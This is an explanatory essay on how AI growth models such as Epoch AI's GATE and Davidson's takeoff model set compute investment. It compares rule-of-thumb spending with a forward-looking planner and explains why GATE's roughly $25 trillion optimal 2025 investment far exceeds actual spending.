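# How AI growth simulations model investment in computing power

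## What growth simulations assume about compute spending

Growth simulations of advanced AI are mathematical models of the world economy in which AI systems gradually take over work that people do now. A computer solves the model year by year for world output, household consumption and investment. The modeler has to decide how much of each year's output goes to compute, meaning computing capacity for AI, measured in operations per year, or the chips that supply it. That choice can produce investment figures far above actual spending. The best known of these simulations is GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which the research organization Epoch AI released in March 2025. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the optimal investment in AI for 2025 in GATE was about $25 trillion. The five largest builders of data centers (Amazon, Alphabet,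 Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) invested $381 billion in long-lived assets of every kind that year, according to Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*.

GATE's figure covers the whole world and includes research on chips and algorithms, while the $381 billion comes from company accounts and includes some spending on warehouses and offices unrelated to AI. The $381 billion also omits another $38 billion that Wachter and Wachter count in 2025 at xAI and four smaller companies that sell computing capacity. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, point out that the big firms increasingly lease data centers, so their reported capital expenditure may understate the buildout by a growing amount. These differences are too small to explain a gap of about 65 to 1. Most of the gap must come from the rule that sets spending in the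 model or from the model's assumptions about what the spending would buy.

### From output to compute and back

The simulations model investment as a loop. GATE starts with gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, at about $110 trillion. Households consume part of it, and another part goes into ordinary capital such as factories and roads. The rest goes to AI, where it pays for chips and the buildings around them, research on better chips, and research on better algorithms. All of this adds to compute, which automates tasks and so raises output, leaving more to divide the next year. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving publishes, has the same main parts: research on software, research on hardware, and rising spending on the computing that builds AI systems.

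Better algorithms let the same chips achieve more, so both models work with effective compute, a measure in which one unit always buys the same AI performance:

effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

Davidson gives the example that one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Epoch AI's technical paper, *GATE* (2025), brings together studies that find the raw computing needed for a given result halves roughly every 8 to 16 months. The measure is convenient but a little crude, because an algorithm that reduces the computing needed for an existing ability counts the same as one that makes a new ability possible, even though only the second widens the range of work AI can do.

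Effective compute is used for training and inference. Training builds an AI model by adjusting its parameters over a large body of data. It is a fixed cost, much like research, because the model's owner can then run any number of copies without training it again. Inference is the computing a model needs each time it does some work, so it is a running cost. In GATE, training mostly determines which tasks AI can do, and inference determines how many "digital workers" do them. Training and inference can partly substitute for each other, because a model given more time to reason can do harder tasks. Epoch AI's default assumption is that 100 times more inference makes up for 10 times less training.

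How companies divide their compute is uncertain. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites one estimate that about 40% went to training in 2024, compared with 90% in GATE. Some of the difference may be because GATE has no separate category for research experiments. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, companies today spend more of each compute dollar on immediate work, and less on building new capability, than GATE's starting point implies.

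By default, AI can do every task in the simulated economy after a training run of about 10^36.5 effective operations. The largest run at the start of the simulation is 5 × 10^25, and no further tasks become automatable until runs reach roughly 10^30.5. After that, the relationship is logarithmic, and each tenfold increase in training adds about a sixth of the tasks that were left at 10^30.5. These are loose estimates, and Epoch AI's documentation gives a range of 10^33 to 10^41 for full automation.

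Tasks in GATE complement one another, so the tasks that only people can do limit total output even when others are automated. The technical paper gives an example in which a third of all tasks suddenly have unlimited labor, and total output rises by a factor of 2.25 but no further.

### Why compute can pile up and workers cannot

A capital stock is the amount of a long-lived asset that exists at a given moment. Investment adds to it, and wear and age subtract from it. AI chips form a capital stock, but human workers don't count as one here, because saving more this year does not produce more adults next year. In GATE, for example, the workforce grows by 0.25% a year whatever people invest. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes digital workers, or "artificial labour", as labor-like in production, because they do tasks that would otherwise need people,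 and capital-like in how they accumulate, because their owners can make more of them. Potlogea and Ho think this difference between human and digital workers drives explosive growth across a range of standard models.

By default, output in GATE depends on ordinary capital raised to the power 0.35 and on labor, human and digital together, raised to the power 0.65. Doubling capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 27%, since 2^0.35 is about 1.27. Doubling both doubles output. In today's economy, investment can't double the workforce, so each further round of investment in capital adds less output than the one before. If compute could do all the work, investment could double both, and these diminishing returns would no longer slow growth.

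How fast the compute can pile up depends on a short piece of bookkeeping:

compute next year = compute this year − depreciation + new purchases

Epoch AI assumes that the stock of compute loses 30% of its value to depreciation each year, compared with 6.5% for ordinary capital. A stock of 100 units would therefore shrink to 70 over a year. If buyers add 50 units, the next year begins with 120. They would have had to add 30 to keep the stock at 100, and 130 to double it. If algorithms also improve by 70% over the year, which is about GATE's starting rate, the 120 units can do as much work as 204 could with the original algorithms. Better algorithms improve every chip, including those already in use, whereas a better chip design improves only the chips that companies buy from then on.

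The evidence for the 30% depreciation rate is rather thin. It comes from the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 graphics processors lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, and later replacements often lasted longer. The GATE paper also mentions obsolescence as a reason for fast depreciation. But the equation measures compute in operations, and an obsolete chip performs as many of those as before, so obsolescence should count only to the extent that owners switch old chips off. Whatever the exact rate, owners have to keep buying chips to maintain their computing power.

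### What changes when the spending rule changes

A separate rule, outside this bookkeeping, sets the size of purchases, and the result is very sensitive to it. Suppose the stock again starts at 100 units and first-year purchases are 50. If purchases stay at 50, the stock after five years is about 155 units, and it can never pass 167, the level at which depreciation cancels out new purchases. If purchases double each year, the stock after five years is about 1,240 units, with the same chips, depreciation rate and starting stock. Automation in GATE depends on how many tenfold increases training compute has gone through, so the economy on the slower path would reach each stage of automation later, if at all.

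Slower growth in compute may slow the growth of AI capabilities nearly proportionally. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) looks at time horizons, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. It calculates that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of time horizons, because research on algorithms also needs compute for experiments and would slow down along with training. If the number of human researchers kept growing at its old pace, the cut would be about 45%. A time horizon that would have doubled every six months would instead double every eleven or twelve months. This result is theoretical and depends on the assumption that compute for experiments and compute for training grow at similar rates.

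Potlogea and Ho reran GATE with a decision-maker who sees only part of the benefit of research and is unsure how much work AI can ever automate. Initial AI investment fell from 24% of GWP to about 15%. In a second version, they kept these changes and also prevented workers from moving from automated tasks to other ones. Growth was then 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, whereas in the default run it may pass 20% with only 30% of tasks automated. This difference can't be attributed to the spending rule alone, because stopping workers from changing tasks also alters the economy, but it suggests that the default growth figures depend on someone being willing to spend on the default scale.

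Timing makes the spending rule harder to choose. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that introduced the model, explains that investment surges before AI produces much of value, because the gain comes from automating sooner. A rule that ties spending to AI's current earnings will miss this surge, while one that uses earnings forecast twenty years ahead can produce it immediately, provided that whoever sets the spending believes the forecast.

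### Best for society, chosen by investors, possible to finance

How much the world will spend on compute involves three questions that are easy to confuse: how much investment would be best for society, how much investors would choose to make, and how much they can finance.

Suppose a data center and the research it supports cost $10 billion and would bring benefits with a present value of $30 billion. Society gains if the project goes ahead. But if the company can charge for only $8 billion of those benefits, with the rest going to customers and to rivals who copy the research, it will not build. If it can charge for $12 billion, it will want to build, but it still has to raise the $10 billion. It may not have enough cash, and lenders may doubt that the project will earn as much as the company expects.

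The $25 trillion is the amount of investment that would be best for society under GATE's assumptions. Epoch AI solves the model for a benevolent planner whose only budget constraint is that the world's consumption and investment together cannot exceed its output. The model has no lenders, interest rates, or companies that could go bankrupt. The GATE paper calls the result a benchmark for an economy with minimal frictions. It adds that the benchmark may be a reasonable forecast if the key markets are competitive, but that it probably overstates investment because real firms capture only part of the value of their research. In its documentation, Epoch AI says more cautiously that the results are conditional on the assumptions and are not its own forecasts.

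Wachter and Wachter model firms that invest to maximize the present value of their earnings, discounted at the return that investors demand. They treat observed spending as evidence of what firms expect AI to be worth. They also assume that financing adjusts without friction, which is a reasonable simplification for their purpose but means that the model cannot be used to predict whether firms would run out of money.

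The gap between $25 trillion and $381 billion could therefore have several causes. The planner's answer may be wrong even for society as a whole, if automation is harder or slower than GATE assumes. It may be right for society, but companies may receive too little of the gain to invest that much. Or companies may want to spend far more than anyone will fund. Potlogea and Ho list many possible reasons for the gap and say they cannot identify the main one.

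Modelers have set compute spending in two ways. Some use a rule of thumb, under which spending follows a trend, stays at a fixed share of output, or responds to a trigger, and nobody in the model weighs future returns. Others assume a forward-looking planner, a single imagined decision-maker who chooses all investment to maximize households' welfare over time.

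## Spending set by a rule of thumb

The simplest rule of thumb is a constant growth rate. Spending that starts at $100 billion and grows by 20% a year reaches about $620 billion after ten years, regardless of how much AI earns. Another rule sets spending at a fixed share of output, so it grows only as fast as the economy. At 1% of a $110 trillion economy, spending is $1.1 trillion. A third rule moves spending to a faster growth path when AI passes some milestone. These rules are easy to program and to compare with past data because the modeler doesn't need a theory of what investors expect.

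In a technical note on catch-up growth, Coefficient Giving uses a fixed share to work out how fast an economy could grow once machines do all the work:

growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − depreciation

In the note's example, machines produce 50 cents of output a year for each dollar they cost. If people invest 25% of output and 5% of the machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 7.5% a year. If better AI then doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 20%, but the share invested stays at 25% even though a dollar of investment now yields twice as much. The formula leaves out the possibility that real savers might respond by investing far more, or by consuming more because they expect to be rich soon.

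### The spending rules in the takeoff model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses a spending rule that combines growth rates, shares of output and a trigger. Its model estimates the length of takeoff, the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could do remotely and the mental part of manual jobs, and are weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that the switch to AI would be profitable and organizations could make it within a year if they prioritized it.

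The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives the training budget roughly as a product:

spending on the largest training run = GWP × share of GWP spent on compute × share of compute used in that run

Both shares follow preset growth rates until they reach a cap. Training spending is GWP multiplied by these shares, so faster economic growth also raises it. If GWP growth goes from 3% to 7%, growth in training spending rises by 4 percentage points. Spending on hardware and software research has its own growth rates.

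The rates change at what Davidson calls "wake-up", the point when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Workers receive about half of the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion, so automating 6% of their work would be worth about $3 trillion a year. When he wrote, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion. He expects governments, militaries and the heads of large technology companies to see AI's potential well before it produces tens of trillions of dollars, probably because of impressive demonstrations. Wake-up therefore depends on what AI could do, and no company in the model has to earn anything from AI first.

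The growth rates in the *Takeoff speeds report* are continuous, so in one year a quantity grows by about 25% at a rate of 22% and triples at a rate of 110%.

| Quantity | Before wake-up | After wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips worldwide | Roughly fivefold growth by 2030, for graphics processors | 22% a year |
| Share of the world's compute in the largest training run | Rises until 2030, then stays constant | 75% or 110% a year |
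| Spending on hardware research | 4% to 5% a year | 17% a year |
| Spending on software research | About 20% a year | 25% a year |

The report's summary gives 75% for growth in the training share, while its detailed discussion gives 110%, based on a guess that the share could rise tenfold every two years. At 75%, the share would only double each year, or quadruple over two years.

The 22% for chips is a guess about how quickly the industry can expand, because the report assumes that after wake-up buyers would pay for more chips than factories could make. Revenue at the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC grew by 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and by 29% a year in the last two of those years. Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew by 20% to 45% a year. Doubling the number of chip factories in the two to five years it takes to build one implies growth of 14% to 35% a year. From these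 figures the report draws ranges of 15–30%, 20–30% and 10–25%, and averages their midpoints.

"Spending" in the takeoff model therefore stands for a number of chips. If a rush of buyers doubled the price of each chip, actual spending on the same number of chips would double, but the model's spending figure would not change. Anyone who compares the model with company accounts has to adjust for changes in chip prices.

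The growth rates for research spending are based on similar comparisons. American defense research spending grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and Nvidia's research budget grew by 19% a year from 2016 to 2021, so 17% for hardware research seemed reasonable. The rate for software research is higher because that field was smaller and already growing by 20% a year or more.

World spending on compute can rise to at most 10% of GWP. About 60% of output goes to wages, and the report supposes that AI doing the work of human brains might receive a similar share. It then cuts this to 10%, because running AI has other costs and owners may receive less for AI's work than people do for theirs. The largest training run can use at most about 10% of the world's compute in a year, for example 30% of it for four months. Together these caps limit spending on the run to about 1% of GWP, and in most simulations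 AI can do every cognitive task before spending gets that high.

The cap on hardware research is less clear, because the full report puts it at 3% of GWP, or about $2.5 trillion, while Davidson's summary puts it at 1%. The higher figure assumes that chip revenues could reach $30 trillion, or about 30% of GWP. The report divides this by six, its estimated ratio of chip revenues to research spending, to get $5 trillion. It then halves the result because $5 trillion is far more than the world spends on all research. The same steps with a 10% cap on compute spending give about $0.8 trillion, or 1% of GWP, so the lower figure fits the rest of the model better.

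### From growth rates to a three-year takeoff

The growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run is the sum of the growth rates of spending, hardware and software. Davidson's best guess is that training AI that can do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of them. If AI doesn't help with research, the post-wake-up rates at first multiply effective compute by about five each year. The multiple falls to about 2.5 once the largest run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. At these rates, takeoff lasts about eight years.

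The full simulation adds delays and bottlenecks, which lengthen takeoff to 12 years. It also lets AI do some of the research and raise economic output, which shortens takeoff to five years. The headline figure of three years is the median of 10,000 runs with parameters drawn from ranges. It is lower than five partly because the typical gap in those runs is about 2,000-fold, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the online version's documentation, reports a median of 3.6 years.

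The faster spending rates start when AI reaches 6% of tasks and takeoff starts at 20%, so the faster rates apply throughout takeoff. If the trigger were at 30% instead, spending would grow at the slower rates early in takeoff, and takeoff would last longer. The three-year result therefore assumes that investors have already noticed what AI can do by the time takeoff starts.

Spending matters most early in takeoff. By a rough calculation in the *Takeoff speeds report*, growing human budgets contribute more to the growth of research than AI's own work does until AI has automated about 25% of cognitive tasks. They contribute more to growth in the number of chips until AI has automated about 45%.

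Davidson also varied one parameter at a time. The seven parameters he lists as most important, led by the compute needed for full automation, include no growth rate of investment. But this test probably understates the combined influence of the spending rules, because he expects investment in different areas to speed up at the same time.

The fastest takeoffs depend heavily on spending. If the gap is only a hundredfold, one buyer could purchase most of a year's output from Nvidia or TSMC, train a model with 100 times more compute than any before it, and cross the gap almost at once. Larger training runs before wake-up would make this less likely, because they would leave less room for a sudden jump.

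A preset growth rate can also make the response to wake-up too slow. Hardware progress in the model depends on cumulative research, so larger budgets take time to have much effect. If growth in annual spending on hardware research rises from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total's growth rate passes 10% only after about eight years. Budgets might instead double right away, and the full report acknowledges that leaving out such a jump could make takeoff look slower than it would be.

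### How harder tasks can bring wake-up forward

The takeoff model uses a training compute requirement for each level of automation, but its users enter only the requirement for 100% of tasks and the gap between 20% and 100%. A formula fills in the rest by making the gap between roughly 1% and 20% half as large as the gap between 20% and 100%, measured in powers of ten. In the best-guess case, automating all tasks takes 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, automating 20% takes 10^32, and automating the easiest tasks takes about 10^30.

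Suppose researchers learn that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than they thought, while the requirement for 20% stays the same. The upper gap grows from four tenfold steps to seven, so the formula widens the lower gap from two steps to three and a half. The requirement for the easiest tasks then falls to about 10^28.5. As a result, AI reaches the 6% mark and investment speeds up about two and a half years sooner, even though the researchers learned nothing new about the easy tasks.

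This comes from the shape of the formula, and a modeler can easily fix it by setting the requirements for early tasks separately, which keeps wake-up where it was. Still, it shows how an error in one part of a model can affect investment through a trigger. Investors who looked ahead would more likely react the other way, since the largest gains from automation would now be further off.

### Extrapolating past trends

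Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast that estimates AI's training needs from comparisons with biological brains, has no trigger and extrapolates past spending growth up to a cap. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, her best-guess case has spending on the largest training run double every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of American GDP, then grow by 3% a year. Effective compute would cross the same 10,000-fold gap in about 11 years at the faster rate of spending growth and 15 years at the slower one, compared with eight years at the post-wake-up rates.

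Extrapolation and the takeoff model differ less on when AI will be able to do every cognitive task. In Davidson's comparison, faster growth in training spending brings that date forward by only about two years, while AI's contribution to research and output before then brings it forward by about six.

His model also relies on extrapolation for the years before wake-up. In the full report, he puts the cost of training PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, at about $10 million and guesses that the largest training run in 2030 will cost about $4 billion, a 400-fold increase in eight years.

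The choice of starting year can matter as much as the choice of rule. Semiconductor industry revenue grew by 6% a year from 2012 to 2020, but by 18% a year from 2018 to 2020. Over eight years, the lower rate would multiply revenue by 1.6 and the higher one by 3.8. Both rates are accurate for their periods, and it isn't possible to tell from the data alone which one will continue.

A modeler can also choose the growth rate as a scenario. For example, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* halves the growth of compute and calculates the effect on AI capabilities. This is a good way to estimate the effects of a slowdown, but it doesn't explain the cause.

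### What a fixed rule misses

A rule of thumb is best supported when its numbers come from a long record of similar decisions. The post-wake-up rates have no such record, and the full report calls them "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". A reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* lists the lack of validation among the model's weaknesses. The reviewer suggests starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicts the next ten years, but adds that the parameters probably reflect those years already. This test also could not check spending after wake-up, because Davidson estimated that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks when he wrote.

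Even a rule that fits the past perfectly may fail when conditions change. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now called the Lucas critique, in 1976 about the forecasting models of his day. Economists estimated how households and firms behaved from past data, then used those estimates to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the past behavior depended on what people expected under the old policies. A new policy changes their expectations and therefore their behavior, so the old estimates no longer hold.

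Compute spending in the takeoff model does not respond to interest rates, although they can determine whether a data center is worth building. Suppose a data center costs $100 million and will return $150 million in five years. At an interest rate of 3%, that return is worth about $129 million today, so the project is worth building. At 10%, it is worth about $93 million, so the project loses money. A heavy tax on chips would not change spending in the model either, unless the modeler entered a lower growth rate, which would only be the modeler's own guess about the tax's effect.

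The model's spending also doesn't respond to changes in what AI earns. If AI companies captured little of the value they created, they might not be able to pay for larger training runs, but spending in the model would still speed up on schedule. Davidson lists this among the limitations of his framework, which doesn't model incentives to invest and relies instead on what he calls "hacky assumptions".

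Another problem with wake-up is that people could anticipate it. A chip factory takes years to build, so a manufacturer that expected demand to surge at the 6% mark would want to start building well before then. If enough manufacturers did so, investment would rise earlier and more gradually, and growth might not change suddenly.

One of two reasonable replies to the Lucas critique is that companies often do budget by rule. They may set capital spending as a share of revenue, or adjust last year's figure and wait for results before they approve a large increase. Over a few years, a rule may describe their spending better than a model that assumes a planner who foresees decades of automation. But companies choose these rules and can drop them when they become too costly, so the reply gets weaker the more AI changes the returns to investment.

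The other reply is that a rule can represent obstacles that nobody knows how to model in detail. The 22% rate for chips is meant to reflect factory construction, a complicated supply chain and a shortage of specialized workers. If these obstacles limit the number of chips, a somewhat higher interest rate would hardly change that number, because buyers would still take every chip that factories could make.

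I think this is the better defense, but it covers only periods when demand exceeds supply.

Construction times limit how fast compute can grow, but buyers can still cancel orders. If AI earned less than investors hoped after wake-up, real spending could fall within months, while spending in the takeoff model would keep growing at 22% a year. *GATE* treats similar limits on growth as adjustment costs, which its planner weighs against expected returns.

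## Spending chosen by a forward-looking planner

GATE's planner chooses how to divide the world's output, this year and in every later year, to give households the most welfare overall. AI spending has no preset growth rate and no wake-up point. At the start of the simulation, it is about $305 billion a year: $200 billion for chips and data centers, $100 billion for hardware research and $5 billion for software research. The planner can raise this spending as far as the world's output allows, and by default it spends about 80 times as much in the first year.

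### What the planner maximizes

One average household stands for everyone in the world. *GATE* defines the household's welfare as a sum over all future time:

welfare = ∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c(t)^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

Here c(t) is consumption per person at time t. The discount rate β is 5% a year, so the planner gives less weight to later welfare. Population growth g, at 0.25% a year, offsets this slightly because more people will be alive to consume. With both rates applied, a given level of welfare per person ten years from now counts about 62% as much as the same level today.

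The parameter η, set at 1.45, determines how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If a person's consumption doubles, one more dollar adds about 37% as much welfare as before. GATE calls η relative risk aversion, but in the default version, where the future is certain, it affects only how the planner trades off consumption between years.

The planner's main constraint is a budget for each year:

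consumption + chips and data centers + hardware research + software research + ordinary capital ≤ output

Similarly, training and inference together cannot use more than the available stock of compute. AI can work only on tasks it is already able to do, and people have to do the rest. By default, workers whose tasks AI takes over move to other tasks immediately and at no cost. Investment cannot be negative, so the planner cannot turn chips back into consumer goods.

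This leaves the planner five independent decisions a year. Four are shares of output, which has five uses, so the fifth share is whatever remains. The other decision is how to split compute between its two uses. The best assignment of workers to tasks, and of inference to automated tasks, can then be calculated directly.

### The last dollar in each use

Suppose the last dollar spent on chips brings future benefits worth $1.30 today, while the last dollar spent on factories brings $1.10. Moving a dollar from factories to chips gains 20 cents. As more money moves, chips become a worse investment, partly because it is expensive to expand production quickly, and factories become a better one. The planner stops when the last dollar earns the same in both. Research has to meet the same test, and so does consumption, where a dollar today is worth exactly a dollar. The best plan therefore satisfies

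discounted return on the last dollar of chips = hardware research = software research = ordinary capital = $1

A use that gets no money at all can have a return below $1. For the others, the discounted return adds up the extra consumption that the dollar makes possible in each later year, after multiplying it by

e^(−βt) × (c(t) / c(0))^(−η)

The first factor discounts for time, and the second for people being richer. For example, if people will consume 10% more next year, a dollar of extra consumption next year is worth about 83 cents today, so an investment that pays off entirely next year must return at least $1.21 for each dollar spent. If consumption stayed the same, $1.05 would be enough.

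Returns to research spending diminish quickly. At the start, $5 billion a year improves software efficiency by 70% a year. Doubling the budget raises this to only about 77%, and $1 trillion a year would raise it to about 150%. Better software is still very valuable, but it would be hard to spend much of a $25 trillion budget usefully on research, so most of the money probably goes to chips. In line with this, Potlogea and Ho report that AI investment in 2025 barely changes when the planner sees only a fraction of the returns to research.

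The returns on different investments also depend on one another. More chips are worth little if AI can do few tasks, and a large digital workforce is worth more if it has factories and equipment to work with. The planner has to choose all the investments together, and for every year at once, because the return on a chip bought in 2025 depends on what AI will be able to do in 2026.

### Dividing compute between training and inference

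An operation used to train AI for new tasks can't also run a digital worker, so the planner gives up some output now to automate a wider range of tasks later. As with the budget for output, the split is best when the last operation is worth as much in training as in inference.

GATE's formula for how far extra inference can make up for missing training is

capability = largest training run × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)

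The multiplier is the amount of inference a task gets divided by the minimum, and m is 2 by default. In the paper's example, the largest training run used 10^30 operations and the multiplier is 100. Since 100^(1/2) is 10, the model can do tasks that would otherwise require a training run of 10^31 operations.

The extra inference makes each digital worker more expensive. The number of digital workers on a task is

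digital workers = inference compute for the task ÷ compute needed per worker

In the example, a task that calls for a training run of 10^31 operations needs 100 times the usual compute per worker. If the planner trains a model of that size, the same chips can run 100 times as many workers on the task. Training can therefore be worthwhile even when it adds no new tasks.

An economist whose review Epoch AI published asked for a clearer explanation of this part of the model. Companies usually charge the most per token, the unit of text a language model processes, for their largest models. A larger model would save compute only if it needed enough fewer steps to make up for the extra compute each step uses. This may well be true for hard tasks, but in GATE it holds for every task beyond the current model's training.

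By default, the multiplier can be as high as 100,000, which makes a training run equivalent to one about 316 times larger. The threshold for new automation, about 10^30.5 operations, applies after this adjustment, so a run of about 10^28 operations is enough to reach it. That is 200 times the largest run at the start of the simulation, but it is also about as much AI compute as the whole world has in the first year. If the planner used all of that compute for training, AI would be close to automating new tasks within a year, before any investment in more chips had taken effect.

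Running AI on the hardest tasks takes far longer to become affordable. GATE assumes that a digital worker needs 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks, based on software that reads printed characters. For the hardest, it assumes 10^24, based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power with some allowance for the brain's efficiency. Even with a fully trained model, the world's starting compute could run only 10,000 digital workers on the hardest tasks. With the largest inference multiplier, a single worker on those tasks would need ten times the world's starting compute.

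The planner has reason to favor training early on and inference later. Once the largest training run reaches 10^36.5 operations, AI can do every task with the least inference compute. Further training then has no value in GATE, which contains no tasks beyond those that people do now.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, questioned whether including inference changes its results at all. The calculation above suggests that it greatly affects timing. Without the multiplier, new automation would need a training run about 60,000 times larger than the first one, instead of 200 times.

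### What the default simulation predicts

The planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of GWP. GATE's technical paper puts gross saving worldwide, which pays for all investment, at about 27% of GWP. If people added this much AI spending to their existing investment, they would have to cut consumption by about a third.

The economy then grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this "far too aggressive to be plausible". The economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025), in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, put the chance of such growth at about one in a thousand. They point out that output would have to rise that much on average across the world economy, including mining and cleaning done by hand. Even if AI could do every remote job, two years would be too short to build the machines for the physical ones.

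Epoch AI's guide to the online version describes the model's numerical predictions as much less reliable than its general patterns. It is reasonable to read the growth figure for the general pattern rather than the exact value, but harder to do so with the investment figure, because its size is the main finding.

The technical paper also gives conflicting values for some of its default settings:

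| Setting | Value in the paper's tables | Value in its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GWP at the start | $110 trillion | $105 trillion and $110 trillion |
| Relative risk aversion (η) | 1.45 | 1.45 and 1.5 |
| Exponent on software research spending | 0.0625 | 0.14 |
| Maximum software efficiency, relative to the start | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Software research spending at the start | $5 billion | $5 billion and $10 billion |
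| Part of the distance to full automation over which new tasks become automatable, in powers of ten | 0.55 | 0.52 and 0.55 |

The paper's own calculations resolve some of these conflicts, giving $110 trillion for GWP, $5 billion for software research and 0.55 for the last setting. The exponent of 0.0625 is probably a mistake, because it falls outside the allowed range in the same table. Epoch AI's current documentation has the same equations for compute, automation and output, so only the numbers conflict.

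None of them comes close to explaining why the planner invests so much. For example, 24% of GWP is $25.2 trillion with the lower GWP figure and $26.4 trillion with the higher one. The ceiling on software has little effect on spending in 2025, though it could matter more in later decades, since another tenfold gain in efficiency would help automate more tasks.

### Why the planner spends $25 trillion

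Potlogea and Ho explain the figure mainly by the value of automation. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that might go to AI that could do all their work, so it can be worth paying a lot to reach full automation sooner.

Suppose full automation is worth $50 trillion a year and extra spending brings it forward by one year. The gain is one additional year of benefits, or $50 trillion. At a discount rate of 5%, that gain is worth about $30 trillion today if the additional year is ten years away, and more than $25 trillion if it is less than 14 years away.

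Wages are only a rough guide to the gain. If AI replaced a worker who then did nothing, output would stay the same and the worker's income would go to the AI's owner. Society gains when digital workers add to the total amount of work. In GATE's production formula, doubling the workforce on every task while ordinary capital stays the same raises output by about 57% (2^0.65 ≈ 1.57), or about $63 trillion a year before the cost of running the digital workers. The $50 trillion is therefore a reasonable estimate for a digital workforce as large as the human one, and a larger one would produce more.

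The discount for being richer works strongly in the other direction. If consumption per person had doubled after ten years, each extra dollar would count for only 37% as much. The $30 trillion would shrink to about $11 trillion, so spending $25 trillion to gain that one year would be a mistake.

So the value of labor justifies the planner's spending only if the gains also arrive soon, as they do in the default simulation. Growth of 23% in 2027 adds about $25 trillion to annual output, roughly as much as the planner invested in AI in 2025. Later investment also contributes to that growth, but the first year's spending still pays off within a few years, before people have become much richer.

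Two assumptions make such a quick return possible. The threshold for new automation is so low that a single year of the world's compute could nearly reach it, and AI is put to use as soon as it can do a task. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model leaves out the time new technologies take to spread and the robots that physical work would require. If companies needed ten years to reorganize around AI, the planner would still want to invest but, based on the calculation above, would probably invest much less at first.

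Raising the threshold alone delays the surge in growth only slightly. When Benzell and Fradkin changed the last setting in the table from 0.55 to 0.4, so that new automation starts at about 40 times more training compute, the surge moved from 2027 to 2028. Even with the most pessimistic settings the website accepted, growth reached 10% in 2030. The delay is short because the planner responds to a higher threshold by building up compute until it reaches that threshold.

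Greenblatt thinks GATE's projections are too conservative. Its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considered most likely, because in his view GATE effectively leaves out AI that is faster or better at research than people. GATE also holds general productivity constant, so AI never invents a better production method outside computing. A planner who expected such inventions would have more to gain from automation, but the inventions would also make people richer, which would weaken the case for saving now.

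### Perfect foresight

The planner in the default simulation has what economists call perfect foresight. It knows exactly how much compute each task requires, how fast research will improve chips, and what output will be in every later year. This simplification is common, but it matters more here than in most models because the investment comes long before the evidence that it will work.

In GATE, extra training brings no benefit between the first training run and a run of about 10^28 operations. It adds no new tasks and doesn't make existing ones cheaper. The planner keeps spending because it knows that runs above that threshold will bring benefits. Investors who judged AI by its results would see training runs grow 200-fold without any improvement, and many would probably stop investing.

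A planner with perfect foresight also never regrets an investment. It doesn't build data centers that stand empty, train a model that fails, or discover too late that another kind of chip was better. GATE's default simulation therefore can't produce a boom and bust in AI spending. Only an optional setting, which Potlogea and Ho used in their reruns, makes the planner unsure how far automation can go.

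### How the computer finds the plan

The welfare formula covers an infinite future, but a computer can only add up a limited number of years. GATE's solver plans for 160 years but reports only the first 80, because the planner invests too little near the end. In the final year, it has no reason to invest because nothing comes afterward, so it consumes everything it can. In the years just before, it has less reason to buy chips because they have little time to earn back their cost.

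Planning for 160 years moves this problem into the part of the plan that the solver discards. Welfare in year 80 counts about 2% as much as welfare today, and welfare in year 160 about 0.05%. Epoch AI tried longer horizons and found that the results hardly changed, so the simulation's end date does not explain the $25 trillion.

The search is a more likely source of errors. With five decisions a year for 160 years, the solver has to choose 800 numbers. It starts with a guess, calculates the household's welfare, and changes all the numbers slightly in the direction that raises welfare. It repeats this until the improvements become very small or it reaches a set number of steps. It may stop at a plan that no small change can improve, even though a very different plan would be better.

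Epoch AI checks the solver's plan by solving the problem again with far fewer decisions, such as a single set of spending shares for the whole period before automation. If the simpler plan gives households more welfare, the detailed plan is not the best available. The welfare formula also becomes almost flat at very high consumption, which makes it hard for the solver to find improvements. As a second check, Epoch AI replaces that part of the formula with a steeper one and looks for a better plan. Its guide still warns users about solver errors and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether the results change sharply.

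### A world without prices

The planner in GATE assigns chips, workers and money directly, so the model has no markets and produces no wages, chip prices or interest rates. The planner's discounting implies a return that each investment must earn, but no lender charges companies that return.

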